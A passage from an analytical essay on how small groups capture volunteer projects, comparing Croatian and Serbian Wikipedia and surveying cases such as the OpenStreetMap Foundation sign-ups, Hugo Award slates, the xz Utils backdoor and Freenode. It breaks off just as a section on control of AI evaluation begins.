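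However, two of the Croatian interviewees had been editing since 2004 and 2005, and two of the Serbian ones had taken on leading roles within two years of their project's founding. They recall the two cultures differing well before 2011, the year by which the Foundation's assessor was sure the group had control. But Admin 1, who closed off promotion on Croatian Wikipedia, also led the generation of administrators whom editors later accused of capturing it. The interviewees may therefore be remembering the first stage of the takeover rather than a weakness that preceded it.

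Wikipedia's public logs record changes in users' rights, so someone could count how many people each edition promoted in its first years, and how quickly. That would be better evidence than recollections from almost two decades later. The answer matters in practice because, if missing rules were only a symptom of capture, a young project would gain little protection by writing some. Most likely, the influence ran both ways, with loose early arrangements letting a small group in and the group then keeping them loose.

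### Size, founders and missing witnesses

In a preprint of the study, Kharazian and colleagues called Serbian Wikipedia "roughly similar in size and age" to the Croatian edition. They dropped the phrase from the published abstract, perhaps because Serbian Wikipedia had about 75 per cent more active editors. A bigger community is harder to outvote, whatever its rules.

The researchers reply that closure widened the gap by driving people away. Their figures allow a rough check. About 7.3 million people speak Serbian as their mother tongue and 4.9 million speak Croatian. If Croatian speakers had edited at the Serbian rate, their edition would have had about 213 active editors a month instead of 181. Population would then account for roughly three-quarters of the gap, and the hostile atmosphere could account for at most the remaining 30 or so editors.

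Even that is uncertain, since rates of editing vary for other reasons. Bosnian speakers edited at an even lower rate than Croatian ones. Thirty more regular editors could have mattered a lot on a project where two dozen people did much of the work, especially if those thirty were the most willing to object. But the difference in size existed before anyone drove them out, and the study cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the rules. Size may also have affected the rules, if the steward was right that small groups of acquaintances see no need for them.

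Luck with founders is another possible explanation. The Serbian project's founder described its first administrators as educated professionals, many of them academics, who wanted to make an encyclopedia. The Croatian project lost its founders early. Kharazian and colleagues treat this loss as part of their account of closed access, but it could be a separate cause. The Croatian project might have had time to write its rules if its founders had stayed another five years, and a rival might have quickly cancelled the Serbian project's generous promotion policy if its founders had left.

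Kharazian and colleagues wrote to two former Croatian administrators who were said to have played key roles in the takeover, but neither replied, so all the descriptions of what Admin 1 and Admin 2 wanted come from critics. This does little to weaken the case that a takeover happened, because the articles, the blocks and the discussion that led to Kubura's ban are good independent evidence of what the group did. It does more to weaken the researchers' explanation for it, since a former administrator might have said that the group would gladly have promoted more people but few had volunteered.

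The researchers concede that their interviewees were unusually involved in governance and tended to see disinformation as a threat. The interviews were in English, so they also missed editors who never join the international discussions, some of whom may have been content under the old administrators.

### The language split

The Foundation's assessor partly blamed the split into national editions, and the administrators' view of their project supports this. Al Jazeera's *Are Croat nationalists pushing a political agenda on Wikipedia?* quotes the assessment's finding that the administrators believed the edition was "intended for the nation-state of Croatia" and should reflect conservative, patriotic views. They would have had difficulty saying that of an encyclopedia shared with Serbs and Bosnians.

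Kharazian and colleagues reply that the split also affected the Serbian and Bosnian editions, and neither was taken over in the same way. This is a good argument against the split as a complete explanation, but the split may still have contributed. Their own model allows for this, because national resonance is half of what they mean by target value, and the split produced encyclopedias with a national audience.

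The undivided Serbo-Croatian edition had a mixed community and avoided capture, as the assessor would have predicted. But it also had few readers, so perhaps nobody thought it worth capturing, and we can't tell from this case whether the mixed community protected it.

In *Croatian takeover was enabled by "lack of bureaucratic openness"*, a review of the study for The Signpost, Bri and Bayer compared the case with Chinese Wikipedia. That edition kept readers from several regions together by converting automatically between their writing systems, and it adopted a policy against writing from any one region's point of view. Bri and Bayer wondered whether similar measures could have kept Serbo-Croatian Wikipedia as a shared edition, and regretted that the interview study did not address the question. Automatic conversion was feasible, since Serbian Wikipedia later adapted the Chinese model to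 switch between the Cyrillic and Latin alphabets. But a shared edition does not guarantee protection against capture either. In 2021 the Foundation banned several Chinese Wikipedia administrators over what it called "infiltration concerns".

Kharazian and colleagues also mention the Chinese case because government pressure may have played a part there. They saw no such pressure in Croatia, so their model doesn't cover it. The model also doesn't cover anything the Croatian and Serbian editions had in common, such as weak oversight from a distant Foundation. Weak oversight can't explain why the Croatian edition was captured and the Serbian one wasn't, but it probably helps explain why the Croatian group lasted so long.

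### Whether Serbian Wikipedia escaped

The comparison depends on Serbian Wikipedia having avoided capture, and not everyone agrees that it did. A Serbian-speaking reader of Bri and Bayer's review called the study "a hysterical read" because Serbian Wikipedia "absolutely did not escape a similar fate". The Foundation's 2021 assessment had already described the Serbian edition as susceptible to nationalist bias and historical revisionism.

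More evidence of bias has appeared since. In 2024 the Serbian magazine *Vreme* gave examples of articles that seemed to play down Serbian war crimes in the 1990s. In 2025 another magazine, *Radar*, found that the edition described anti-corruption protests in terms close to the government's, including as an attempted "colour revolution". In March 2026 the Foundation banned six Serbian editors, and three more administrators then gave up their powers voluntarily. When Bluerasberry and colleagues reported the news that April, the edition had only ten active administrators for more than 700,000 articles.

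The researchers answer the earlier complaints in *A new paper on the risk of nationalist governance capture*, the Community Data Science Collective's summary for general readers. They accept that both editions contained nationalist bias and revisionism, but hold that only the Croatian one was captured. This distinction is sound, because a community whose members mostly share a slant can write slanted articles while its elections and appeals still work.

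Public information about the 2026 bans doesn't settle whether Serbian Wikipedia later crossed that line. An experienced Serbian editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six had no apparent connection and did not seem to act as a coordinated political group. They reportedly included supporters and opponents of the government, and people with little record of political editing. If so, they look quite unlike the Croatian circle of friends and allies. But the editor was anonymous, and outsiders cannot check the account without the Foundation's reasons for the bans. A member of the local chapter's board said that even the chapter knew nothing about how the bans had come about.

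The bans do show that early openness, formal rules and a well-established chapter were not enough to keep Serbian Wikipedia out of serious trouble two decades later. Kharazian and colleagues rated its risk of capture as low, not zero, and did not predict that it would be free of bias. But if evidence of a Serbian takeover emerged, their comparison would lose its only example of a valuable project that had avoided capture, and with it most of the reason to think that openness and formal rules had made the difference.

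## How a few people come to run volunteer communities

Croatian Wikipedia's founders gradually left, but the few positions they had created with power over everyone else remained. Most volunteer communities create positions like these, and a few people often end up holding them without anyone planning it. Anyone who later wants to capture the community can take over powers that already exist.

### The iron law of oligarchy

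The German sociologist Robert Michels, whose book on political parties appeared in English in 1915, asked why democratically run parties became less democratic as they grew. He called his answer the iron law of oligarchy (oligarchy means rule by a few). Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy*, separate it into two claims. The structural claim is that a small group of professional leaders monopolises authority as an organisation becomes large and complex. The claim about goals is that these leaders acquire an interest in preserving the organisation, and change what it does in ways that diverge from its members' interests.

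The International Typographical Union, a printers' union, is a famous exception to the law. Seymour Martin Lipset and his colleagues studied it in the 1950s and gave much of the credit for its remarkably democratic institutions to its members' habit of taking part at every level. Wikis, websites that their users write together, looked like promising candidates for another exception, because a wiki can have any number of administrators at no cost and anyone can help write its rules. But contributors can also leave easily, and some research on voluntary associations suggests that those that are easier to leave tend to be less democratic.

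### Friendship and hidden structure

Michels wrote about parties with formal offices. Freeman (1972), in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, argued that a few people can also come to control small groups that have none. She was writing about the women's liberation movement, where many groups rejected leaders and formal structure on principle. In her view, every group has a structure, because people differ in talent, background and temperament. If a group has no written rules for making decisions, only the insiders know how it makes them.

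The insiders Freeman describes are friends who take part in the same politics, socialize, and consult each other when a decision comes up. They are seldom conspirators. A newcomer joins them by finding a sponsor and cultivating that person's friendship, which takes more time than someone with a full-time job can usually spare. The insiders also choose people for the qualities they like in a friend, which may have little to do with competence.

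Members never gave this informal elite its power, so they have no way to take it back. Freeman thought that people who want to keep their influence will usually try to behave responsibly, but the group cannot force them to. Formal rules leave the friendships in place, but they make it harder for one circle to dominate and give everyone else some means of challenging it. She thought the healthiest arrangement was often a formal structure in which two or more circles compete for office and the other members choose between them. Serbian Wikipedia, with its mixed politics and written election rules, came fairly close to this arrangement.

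Freeman based the essay on her knowledge of the movement and offered no systematic evidence. Levine replied in *The Tyranny of Tyranny* (Black Rose, 1974), accepting that Freeman wrote in good faith but accusing her of distortion. Freeman allowed that an unstructured group can work if it is small and homogeneous, has one narrow task, communicates constantly, and has no indispensable members. She put the limit at about five people, or 10 to 15 if they split into overlapping subgroups. Many wikis and software projects start out roughly like this, which may be why their members see no need for rules until the group no longer meets these conditions.

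### A test on 683 wikis

Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill, who later worked on the Croatian study, tested the iron law on wikis hosted by Wikia (now Fandom). They ranked all 76,473 of its wikis by number of contributors and took the largest 1 per cent. After they removed those with corrupted data, 683 remained. The median wiki had 218 contributors and seven administrators. They divided the records, which covered every edit from 2004 to April 2010, into weeks.

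They used three measures. The first was the number of new administrators, since a fall would suggest that the top posts were closing. The second was administrators' share of the edits to policy pages, since a rise would suggest that administrators were taking over the running of the wiki. The third was how often administrators undid the work of experienced contributors, which tested whether leaders' goals had diverged from members'. Contributors counted as experienced if they had at least five surviving edits and no more than a quarter of their edits undone, which kept most spam and vandalism out of the count.

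| Measure, per week | Change when a wiki has about 2.7 times as many contributors |
|---|---|
| Odds of appointing a new administrator | 19% lower |
| Administrators' edits to policy pages | About 3% higher |
| Experienced contributors' edits undone by administrators | About 5% higher |

These figures are adjusted for the wiki's age and activity level. The paper's text links the 3 and 5 per cent increases to only 1 per cent growth in contributors, but its regression table implies the much weaker relationship shown here.

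All three results are in the direction Michels predicted, but they are not equally convincing. The drop in appointments is substantial. On Seattle Wiki, for example, the number of contributors rose steadily until 2010, but nobody became an administrator after late 2005. Shaw and Hill acknowledge that the other two effects are only fractions of an edit per week in a typical wiki. Undoing someone's edit is also weak evidence that an administrator's goals have changed, since the administrator may have been right to undo it. The study therefore supports the structural claim much better than the claim about goals.

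The main challenge came from Piotr Konieczny, who studied English Wikipedia in 2009 and concluded that it resisted oligarchy. He credited the transparency of wiki software and an "idealistic anti-oligarchic majority" of editors. By 2017 he was less optimistic about the Arbitration Committee. According to *Templates and sovereignty* (Jankowski, Celis Bueno and colleagues, 2026), he found that a few very active members dominated most of its decisions, largely because the other volunteers lacked time.

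Jankowski and his colleagues found something similar in how Wikipedia makes policy. They traced 15 rules through 15 years of edits, mainly on the English and Spanish editions, with comparisons to the Arabic, Dutch and French ones. A very small number of editors decided when a page had the community's consensus, which Wikipedia's policies are supposed to reflect. They did this by adding a box at the top that declared the page a policy. Editors held votes and discussions, but on a scale far too small to represent the whole community.

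Early arrivals also have an advantage. Hwang and Shaw (2022), in *Rules and Rule-Making in the Five Largest Wikipedias*, examined 780 rule pages and found a burst of rule-making in each edition's first years. After that, editors increasingly discussed the rules instead of changing them. Rule-writing remained open, and nearly 47,000 contributors had edited the English edition's rule pages by the end of 2020. But a handful of people can decide that something is policy before thousands of others adjust its wording.

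### Powers that come with the software

On many platforms, the software gives whoever starts a group full control of it, with no end date, so authority is concentrated before the community has had time to grow or form cliques. Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, calls this "implicit feudalism". His *Implicit Feudalism* (2021) traces it to early bulletin-board services, which often ran on a computer in the operator's home. Users were in effect guests, and an operator who disliked them could shut the service down. Later platforms kept this arrangement even though they no longer depended on anyone's home computer.

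In *Governable Spaces* (2024), Schneider contrasts his mother's garden club with a 500-person email group he ran. When the club's members disagreed, they could turn to eight pages of bylaws. Schneider wanted to run the email group democratically too, but the software offered no elections, no way to resolve disputes and no template for bylaws. He could have organised a vote, but nothing would have obliged him to carry out the result.

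The pattern holds on quite different platforms. For *The Relational Origins of Rules in Online Communities*, Kiene, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 40 leaders of communities on Reddit, Fandom and the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. On all three, whoever creates a community leads it by default and can appoint others to help.

Communities can override the default. Wikipedia and the Debian operating system, two of Schneider's examples of online democracy, both needed extensive planning and custom software to do so.

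### Projects that limited their founders

*Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) treats as an open question whether open-source projects, whose code anyone may copy and change, follow conventional power structures. Debian is the best-known evidence that they don't have to. It began changing its governance in 1997 and had annual elections after several years.

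Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro studied this change in 2007. Debian's members agreed to give their leaders formal authority but limited it through democratic procedures that let them try out different ideas of what a leader should do. As those ideas broadened, building up the organisation came to matter more than technical contributions in determining who became a leader. Michels argued that formal organisation helps leaders escape control, but Debian's members used it to gain control, because they could vote on who held a defined office and limit its powers.

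Other projects have also moved away from a single leader. The developers of Django, a tool for building websites, switched to a core team in 2014 and adopted a more inclusive arrangement in 2020. The founder of the programming language Python gave up his role in 2018, and the language's developers then set up an elected board. They collected proposals for the new system through the process they already used for technical changes. Linux, however, has kept its founder in charge.

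Famous cases can't show what most projects do. *Patterns in the Transition From Founder-Leadership to Community Governance of Open Source* (Noori, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) examines governance files from 637 projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing open-source code. These files set out who may do what in a project. The researchers compared each project's earliest and latest versions between 2014 and 2022. They used software to identify the roles each file named, the actions it covered, and whether it permitted, advised or required those actions. The main comparisons use only the 279 projects that had versions from different days.

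The files became somewhat more detailed. The average file mentioned 4.0 types of role, up from 3.5, and 4.5 types of action, up from 3.9, but each increase shrank to about 0.2 when the researchers corrected for the greater length of later files. Oversight bodies rose from 1.6 to 2.7 per cent of the roles mentioned. The share for project leaders did not change measurably, nor did the share of actions that give someone authority over others.

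This is modest evidence that projects moved to community rule. Noori and colleagues studied what projects wrote about their governance, and a founder can publish a careful list of committees while keeping the only account that can change the code. Statements about what people can or may do outnumbered prohibitions by about 40 to 1. A duty, such as having to hold an election, can also limit a leader, but a longer governance file does not by itself mean that anyone has less power.

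### How much a large majority means

Elections are an obvious alternative to rule by a founder, but they restrain officers only if voters examine the candidates. On English Wikipedia, votes on prospective administrators are public, signed and accompanied by a short reason. They arrive over about a week, so later voters can read what earlier ones wrote. *Endorsement Without New Evidence* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 198,275 of these votes from 4,003 elections between 2003 and 2013 to see how much new scrutiny each vote added.

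They used word lists to score every comment on five features, put the scores on a common scale, and combined them:

substance = strength of sentiment + certainty + specificity + evidence − deference

Evidence includes links to particular edits or policies, and deference includes phrases such as "per nom" ("for the reasons the nominator gave"). The researchers then calculated how far each comment fell short of the substance they would expect from its length and vote. A bare "Support per nom" falls well short, but an equally brief comment that names specific work does not.

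As an election went on, votes became slightly more deferential and contained slightly less evidence. From the first voter to the last, deference rose by 0.12 standard deviations and evidence fell by 0.08. The overall pattern held when the researchers accounted for each voter's usual habits, and it was weaker among editors at the centre of the voting community than among those at its edges.

The pattern was stronger in close elections than in landslides, which suggests that voters were not simply joining the winning side. Once Chen and colleagues accounted for how much earlier voters had written, a voter's place in the voting order made no difference. Evidence from earlier voters predicted later deference, but having many earlier "per nom" votes did not. Many late voters may have read the evidence, agreed with it and seen no reason to repeat it.

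So a candidate with 95 per cent support has probably had less independent scrutiny than the figure suggests, but the study does not show how much less, because it does not estimate what share of a typical majority is deferential. A voter who writes "per nom" may still have spent an hour checking the candidate's record. The researchers had also not yet checked the automatic scores by having people read a sample of the comments.

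They also found that administrators whose voters had written thinner comments were no less active after the elections and no more likely to lose their powers for misconduct. This is reassuring about ordinary elections on a large, well-watched edition. It is weaker evidence about capture, because the main index gives higher scores to administrators who do a lot and stay a long time, and the Croatian group would have scored well on both counts.

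### Concentrated authority and capture

A community can be an oligarchy without being captured, because capture also requires the people in control to use their power for their own ends, and many don't. Linux has thrived under its founder. Noori and colleagues cite research on self-hosted game communities in which the most successful ones gave their administrators even more power than the software did. Schneider doesn't want every project to be a democracy. He points out that Debian builds on the Linux kernel, which one person controls, and that Ubuntu, which a company controls, builds on Debian.

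Unelected leaders may still respond to complaints. Smith and Hill (2026), in *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit*, followed 316 Reddit communities that had been through a public conflict involving their moderators, the volunteers who set and enforce the rules. Over periods averaging 37 days, a community had an estimated 22 per cent chance of changing a rule or a moderator if it had 0.1 posts a day criticising its moderators, and a 38 per cent chance if it had 1.2. Departures made almost no difference. The chance was 32 per cent if no active members left and 33 per cent if 2.2 per cent of them did.

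These are correlations, and some of the new rules may have been attempts to silence the critics. Smith and Hill also could not count deleted posts, so a community whose leaders suppressed criticism by deleting posts would look quieter than it was. Still, the weak result for departures fits the Croatian case, where people who left in protest only made the group more secure.

Even a founder who listens to complaints will eventually leave, and using wide powers well does not limit them for successors. On Croatian Wikipedia, those successors were Admin 1 and the rest of the second generation.

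## How organised groups have taken over other open projects

Admin 1 rose through Croatian Wikipedia's ranks over several years, but other groups have tried to take over projects without working their way up. One company signed up a hundred of its staff as members of a mapping foundation in a single day, and the owner of a chat network's holding company took control of the network from the volunteers who had run it for years. Several of these attempts depended on a vote, so it helps to know how many votes a determined minority needs.

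### The arithmetic of a bloc

Suppose T independent members vote on a candidate for office, all of them against, while a bloc of b members votes in favour. If the candidate needs a share s of the votes, the bloc wins when

b / (T + b) ≥ s, or b ≥ sT / (1 − s)

If all 20 independent voters oppose the bloc's candidate and the threshold is 70 per cent, the bloc needs 47 votes. It would normally need fewer, because some independents would support its candidate or not vote.

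Removing the candidate once in office also takes 70 per cent of the vote. If all 20 independent members vote for removal, the bloc needs more than (1 − s)T / s votes, or about 8.6, to block it. Nine are enough, since 20 votes out of 29 is 69 per cent.

A high threshold therefore makes it hard to remove people from office as well as to elect them. With a simple majority, the bloc would need about 20 votes either to elect its people or to keep them in office. At 70 per cent, a group that gets its people elected while nobody is paying attention can keep them there with nine votes, about a fifth of what it would need to elect them against full opposition. In a project with two dozen very active editors, as Croatian Wikipedia had in 2013, a group could find nine friends or sockpuppets without much difficulty.

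### Paying to join

OpenStreetMap is a free map of the world that volunteers edit. The OpenStreetMap Foundation supports it, and the Foundation's paying members elect its board. On 15 November 2018, 100 people joined the Foundation, which then had about 1,040 members. Most of their email addresses led back to a single internet address belonging to GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company that did mapping work for other firms, according to the Foundation's *100 new OSMF membership accounts on 2018.11.15*. At the usual fee of £15, 100 memberships cost £1,500. The previous election drew 489 ballots, according to a post on OpenStreetMap that urged mappers to join before the next one, so 100 more would have been about a sixth of the total.

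According to the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *GlobalLogic*, a GlobalLogic manager wrote that the staff had joined voluntarily after an "encouraging post". Steve Friedl and Guillaume Rischard, who investigated for the Foundation's Membership Working Group, concluded after more than a month that the sign-ups were an "orchestrated, directed campaign" and that the company's explanations contradicted one another. They did not know the motive but strongly suspected an attempt to influence the board election. Rischard was a candidate in that election, which is a reason for some caution about the suspicion. His candidacy matters less for the finding that the sign-ups were coordinated, because that finding rests largely on account data.

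The new members could not vote because they had joined less than a day too late. The rules required 30 days' membership before the annual meeting on 15 December, and the Foundation set the cutoff at the start of 15 November. The Foundation has acknowledged that this was not the only legal way to read the rule, and GlobalLogic appealed to the board about the deadline.

The board could also have acted on its own. It had seven days to reject any application without giving a reason. In 2011 it had made a similarly large group of new members from the company Skobbler wait until after the election, though nobody suspected Skobbler of wrongdoing. This time the board voted down a proposal to reject the applications while the working group investigated. GlobalLogic offered to withdraw the memberships in February 2019, and the board accepted.

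Later that year the members tightened the rules. The OpenStreetMap Foundation's *Annual General Meetings/2019/Suggested AoA Changes revised* (2019) gives the votes on three changes, each of which needed 75 per cent to pass. The third column shows what would have happened if GlobalLogic's 100 members had stayed, been entitled to vote, and all voted no.

| Change | Actual support | Support with 100 more votes against |
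|---|---|---|
| The board has 30 days, not 7, to reject an applicant | 93% | 74.6% |
| Members must wait 90 days, not 30, to vote | 83% | 66.3% |
| Members must wait 180 days to join the board | 90% | 72.4% |

All three would have failed, so a bloc that arrived too late to elect anyone could still have stopped the Foundation from protecting itself against another bloc.

The Foundation also tried to make blocs less effective by recruiting more members. From August 2020, anyone who had mapped on at least 42 days in the past year could join for free. *Growth of the OpenStreetMap Foundation membership* (Schouppe, 2020) reports that membership rose from 1,503 to 1,939 by mid-November, and argues that a larger membership makes it harder to "buy your way into power". A reader soon pointed to an account that edited often without improving the map. Schouppe agreed that an account abusing the scheme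 would look like this, though there were other possible explanations.

Companies had joined a Swedish committee in much the same way in 2007, and there they did get to vote. Microsoft wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to adopt its office document format, Office Open XML (OOXML). National standards bodies vote at ISO, and a working group at the Swedish Standards Institute (SIS) was deciding Sweden's vote. After six months of discussion, most of its members seemed likely to reject the format. Six were against and three were abstaining, according to *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007).

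Then 23 companies joined the SIS working group, some of them only the day before the vote, and the group approved OOXML. Linux Pro Magazine's *Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden* (2007) reports that a campaign group opposed to OOXML counted about 20 Microsoft partners among the newcomers. An SIS spokeswoman confirmed in The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) that the rules allowed companies to join at the last minute. Joining the working group cost 15,000 kronor, and small companies paid another 2,000 for general membership. At those rates, 23 votes cost about $52,000.

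Some of the newcomers had an incentive to vote yes. According to the Dutch magazine Computable, a manager at Microsoft's Swedish office admitted that an employee had promised partner companies extra marketing money if they voted for the format. In BetaNews' *Swedish Standards Vote on OOXML Declared Invalid, SIS to Abstain* (2007), Microsoft's director of standards blamed this one employee for overstepping. In its own account, *Open XML*, Microsoft regrets the employee's email but maintains that the newcomers chose freely, that IBM had also been recruiting, and that Google had also joined late. SIS agreed that both sides had joined "very late".

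SIS annulled the vote because it had evidence that one participant had broken the rules by voting more than once, not because of the recruitment. It gave no other reason, according to The Register's *SIS nixes OOXML approval* (2007). There was no time for another ballot, so Sweden abstained at ISO. Without the newcomers, it would probably have voted no.

ISO published the standard in November 2008, after a bitter process in which it dismissed appeals from several national bodies. The Swedish case cannot show that packed committees decided the result, because Sweden's vote did not count towards it.

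### Slate voting at the Hugo Awards

A minority voting as a bloc can win if everyone else's votes are scattered. The Hugo Awards are annual prizes for science fiction and fantasy. Members of the World Science Fiction Convention (Worldcon) nominate works, and in 2015 the five works with the most nominations in each category became finalists. The members then ranked the finalists to choose a winner.

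The Hugo Awards nomination process had worked for decades without slates, which are organised lists of works to nominate. In 2013 the author Larry Correia encouraged like-minded readers to register and vote, and the resulting movement called itself the Sad Puppies. By 2015 there were two overlapping slates, the second from a more radical group called the Rabid Puppies. Quinn and Schneier (2016) report in *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs* that slated works took all five places in seven of the 17 categories before some authors withdrew or proved ineligible.

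They give an example in which 800 voters each nominate three works from a field of 20. Those 2,400 nominations might leave each work with between 80 and 160. If another 200 people all nominate the same five works, each of the five gets 200 nominations, and a fifth of the voters have chosen every finalist. A slate also makes voting easier for people who have not read the works, because they can support it if they share its organisers' politics.

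The slates could keep other works off the ballot, but they could not control the final vote. Members can rank "No Award" above any finalist, and it won in five categories, as many times as in the awards' entire previous history. The only slated winner was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which was popular enough to have become a finalist anyway.

Slate voting was gaming, not governance capture. The slates' supporters followed the existing rules and never controlled the business meeting of the World Science Fiction Society (WSFS), which can change them. In 2015 the meeting considered a new way to count nominations, called E Pluribus Hugo. Its proposers wanted to ensure that no group, whether a minority or a majority, could "disproportionately dominate an entire category", as the WSFS (2016) minutes record. The count works as follows:

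1. Each ballot is worth one point in a category, split equally among the works on it.
2. The administrators take the two works with the fewest points and eliminate whichever appears on fewer ballots.
3. They split each ballot's point again among its surviving works, and repeat the process until only the finalists remain.

A slate's five works appear on the same ballots, so they split the same points and tend to eliminate one another. Other voters lose little by nominating an obscure favourite, because if it is eliminated, their point is divided among their remaining choices.

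Quinn, who helped design the system, and Schneier tested it by adding imaginary blocs to the real 2014 ballots. The table shows what share of all voters a perfectly disciplined bloc had to make up.

| Places out of five | Old count | E Pluribus Hugo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.5% | 26% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 19% | 54% |

The new count would have had a smaller effect on the actual 2015 ballots. It would have removed one slated work in each of six categories and two in each of two others, leaving at least one work from outside the slates in every category analysed. The slates would still have held most of the places in some categories, because few of the other voters nominated the same works. In the novelette category, only 24 per cent of voters outside the bloc had nominated any of the five works most popular among those voters.

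The business meeting passed the proposal by 186 votes to 62. Rule changes must pass in two successive years, so the slates dominated several categories again in 2016, and the new rule first applied in 2017. One member had wanted to wait and see whether the problem would last, but another replied that, given the two-year rule, waiting would mean three years of slates instead of two.

But the slow procedure also protected the rules. Members can vote at the meeting only in person, according to Worldcon 75 (2017), that year's convention. The slates had several hundred supporters, and about 125 more opponents in the room would have defeated the proposal in 2015, but travelling to a convention is much harder than nominating from home. To pass their own rule changes, the supporters would have needed a majority at two conventions in a row. The in-person requirement also denies a vote on the rules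 to members who can't afford the trip.

Nobody visibly tried to sweep a category in 2017. That year's Hugo administrator, writing in a personal capacity in *The 2017 WSFS Business Meeting* (From the Heart of Europe, 2017), partly credited the new count but accepted that other factors had contributed. A smaller slate, mostly with one work per category, got some of its works onto the ballot. The new count makes this easier because a voter who nominates only one work gives it a whole point. The administrator approved of this because it also helps fans of obscure work, and the other members can still vote down the slate's works.

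According to the WSFS (2016) agenda, the change would lapse unless the 2022 meeting approved it again. *Worldcon WSFS Business Meeting 3 Summary* (2016) reports that the 2016 meeting added a clause letting any later meeting suspend the change. *Worldcon 2022 Day 3* (Standlee, 2022) describes a long debate on the merits of the change, after which the members voted 59 to 26 to keep it.

### Taking over from a tired maintainer

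Some projects have no elections for a group to win, because one overworked person runs them. For many years, Lasse Collin worked largely alone to maintain xz Utils, a compression tool that most versions of Linux include. In late 2021, an account named Jia Tan began to contribute useful changes. The following spring, other accounts with almost no history elsewhere complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to hand it to someone else. Collin replied that long-term mental health problems had limited the time available for an unpaid hobby project.

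Jia Tan gradually became a second maintainer with the power to publish new versions. Two of those versions, released in early 2024, contained a hidden back door. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it that March after noticing that logins on a test machine were taking slightly too long. The versions had not yet reached most Linux users.

No rule or officer stopped this takeover. The code was public, but hardly anyone checked what the maintainers released. Collin had not kept newcomers out, and Jia Tan gained authority through two years of apparently good work. A careful project with written rules for promotion might well have promoted the same account, but it would probably also have had more people in a position to notice what the account did next.

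### Owning the servers

Freenode was a chat network where many open-source projects held their discussions. Volunteers ran it, but in 2017 their head of staff transferred a company called Freenode Limited to the entrepreneur Andrew Lee. The volunteers kept running the network much as before until 2021, when a dispute began over who controlled it. Lee maintained that it was lawfully his. Most of the staff resigned that May and set up a rival network, Libera Chat. Freenode's new management then seized hundreds of chat rooms, many belonging to projects that had announced they were moving.

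Freenode's volunteer staff had no vote or appeal that could override the owner, but they could leave, and many of the projects went with them. Leaving worked much better than on Croatian Wikipedia because the staff left together and gave everyone the same place to go. Users also had less to leave behind, since a chat room is easy to recreate elsewhere, while an encyclopedia has thousands of articles and a place at the top of search results.

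### Gaining office from inside

Chinese Wikipedia is the closest of these cases to the Croatian one, because the dispute was over who held administrator powers. A group called Wikimedians of Mainland China formed in 2017 without recognition from the Wikimedia Foundation. Its members clashed with editors from Taiwan and Hong Kong, especially over the Hong Kong protests of 2019 and 2020. In July 2021 the Hong Kong Free Press reported that several members had threatened to report Hong Kong editors to the national security police.

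That September, the Foundation banned seven users from all its sites and removed the administrator rights of 12 others, including four of the edition's ten most active administrators. It said that people had tried to manipulate articles and administrator elections, and that some editors had been physically harmed. Electing administrators may have been little help, since even an honest count can't make an election fair if voters are afraid of the winners.

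The group called the Foundation's actions baseless. One of the banned users, En-Min Yan, had earlier told an interviewer, "The Chinese Wikipedia is a strategic point. If you don't capture, others will." His remark is good evidence that at least one member thought the project was worth capturing, but it does not show who, if anyone, was directing the group. The Foundation did not accuse the Chinese government, and nobody has proved that the government was behind the group.

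It is also unclear how close the group came to control. The news site Stand News counted 38 administrators from mainland China in 2021, half of those whose region it gave. These administrators did not necessarily belong to the group, and most of the world's Chinese speakers live on the mainland. The Foundation acted against people it considered dangerous before anyone had shown that they fully controlled the edition's decisions. On Croatian Wikipedia, it had left such action to volunteers. Some of the banned users later built a separate encyclopedia, Qiuwen Baike, in line with mainland rules.

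### How the cases fit the Wikipedia model

Kharazian and colleagues judged the risk of capture to be highest for a valuable project with personal rule and closed access to authority. The table shows how each case rates on these conditions. The ratings are approximate, especially for Chinese Wikipedia.

| Case and route | Worth controlling? | Authority closed to outsiders? | Personal rule? | Result |
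|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian Wikipedia: succession and rigged elections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Control for about a decade |
| OpenStreetMap Foundation: bulk enrolment | Yes | No | No | No votes gained |
| Swedish OOXML committee: packing | Yes | No | No | Won a vote, which SIS annulled |
| Hugo Awards: slate voting | Yes | No | No | Dominated many categories for two years |
| xz Utils: succession | Yes | Partly, since one person decided | Yes | Control of releases until discovery |
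| Freenode: legal ownership | Yes | Yes, at the owner's level | Partly | Kept the network but lost most of its staff |
| Chinese Wikipedia: infiltration | Yes | No | Partly | Disputed; the Foundation intervened |

The OpenStreetMap Foundation, the Swedish committee and the Hugo Awards all had open access and formal rules, but organised groups still attacked them, using the open access to do so. None of the attacking groups gained lasting control. These cases therefore fit the model of capture reasonably well if capture means holding on to power, but badly if it means winning a vote.

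These cases are still weak support. They are known because somebody noticed, and people are more likely to notice in a body with public rules and published votes. A table like this might miss a group that quietly captured an open, formal organisation. It also leaves out the many closed, informal projects that nobody has tried to take over.

These projects were also open in different ways. On early Serbian Wikipedia, people gained authority by editing for a month or two. The OpenStreetMap Foundation and the Swedish committee gave a vote to anyone who paid the fee, even people who had contributed nothing, which mostly helps whoever has the most money or staff. The Foundation later moved towards the Serbian approach by lengthening waiting periods and giving active mappers free membership.

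Contributing to a project does not reliably show loyalty to it, as Jia Tan showed on xz Utils. Early Serbian Wikipedia had many officers who could watch a new officer, but on xz Utils only one other person had the same powers as Jia Tan, and that person was exhausted.

Freenode shows a larger gap in the model. Every Wikipedia edition runs on the Wikimedia Foundation's servers, so comparing editions can't show what happens when the owner changes. Even if Freenode's volunteers had written excellent rules for choosing and removing their officers, Lee would still have owned the company.

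## What control of AI evaluation is worth

Croatian Wikipedia was worth controlling because it had a large audience. Hardly anyone reads an AI benchmark, so its value to someone seeking control depends on how widely its scores are reported and who acts on them.

### How a score travels

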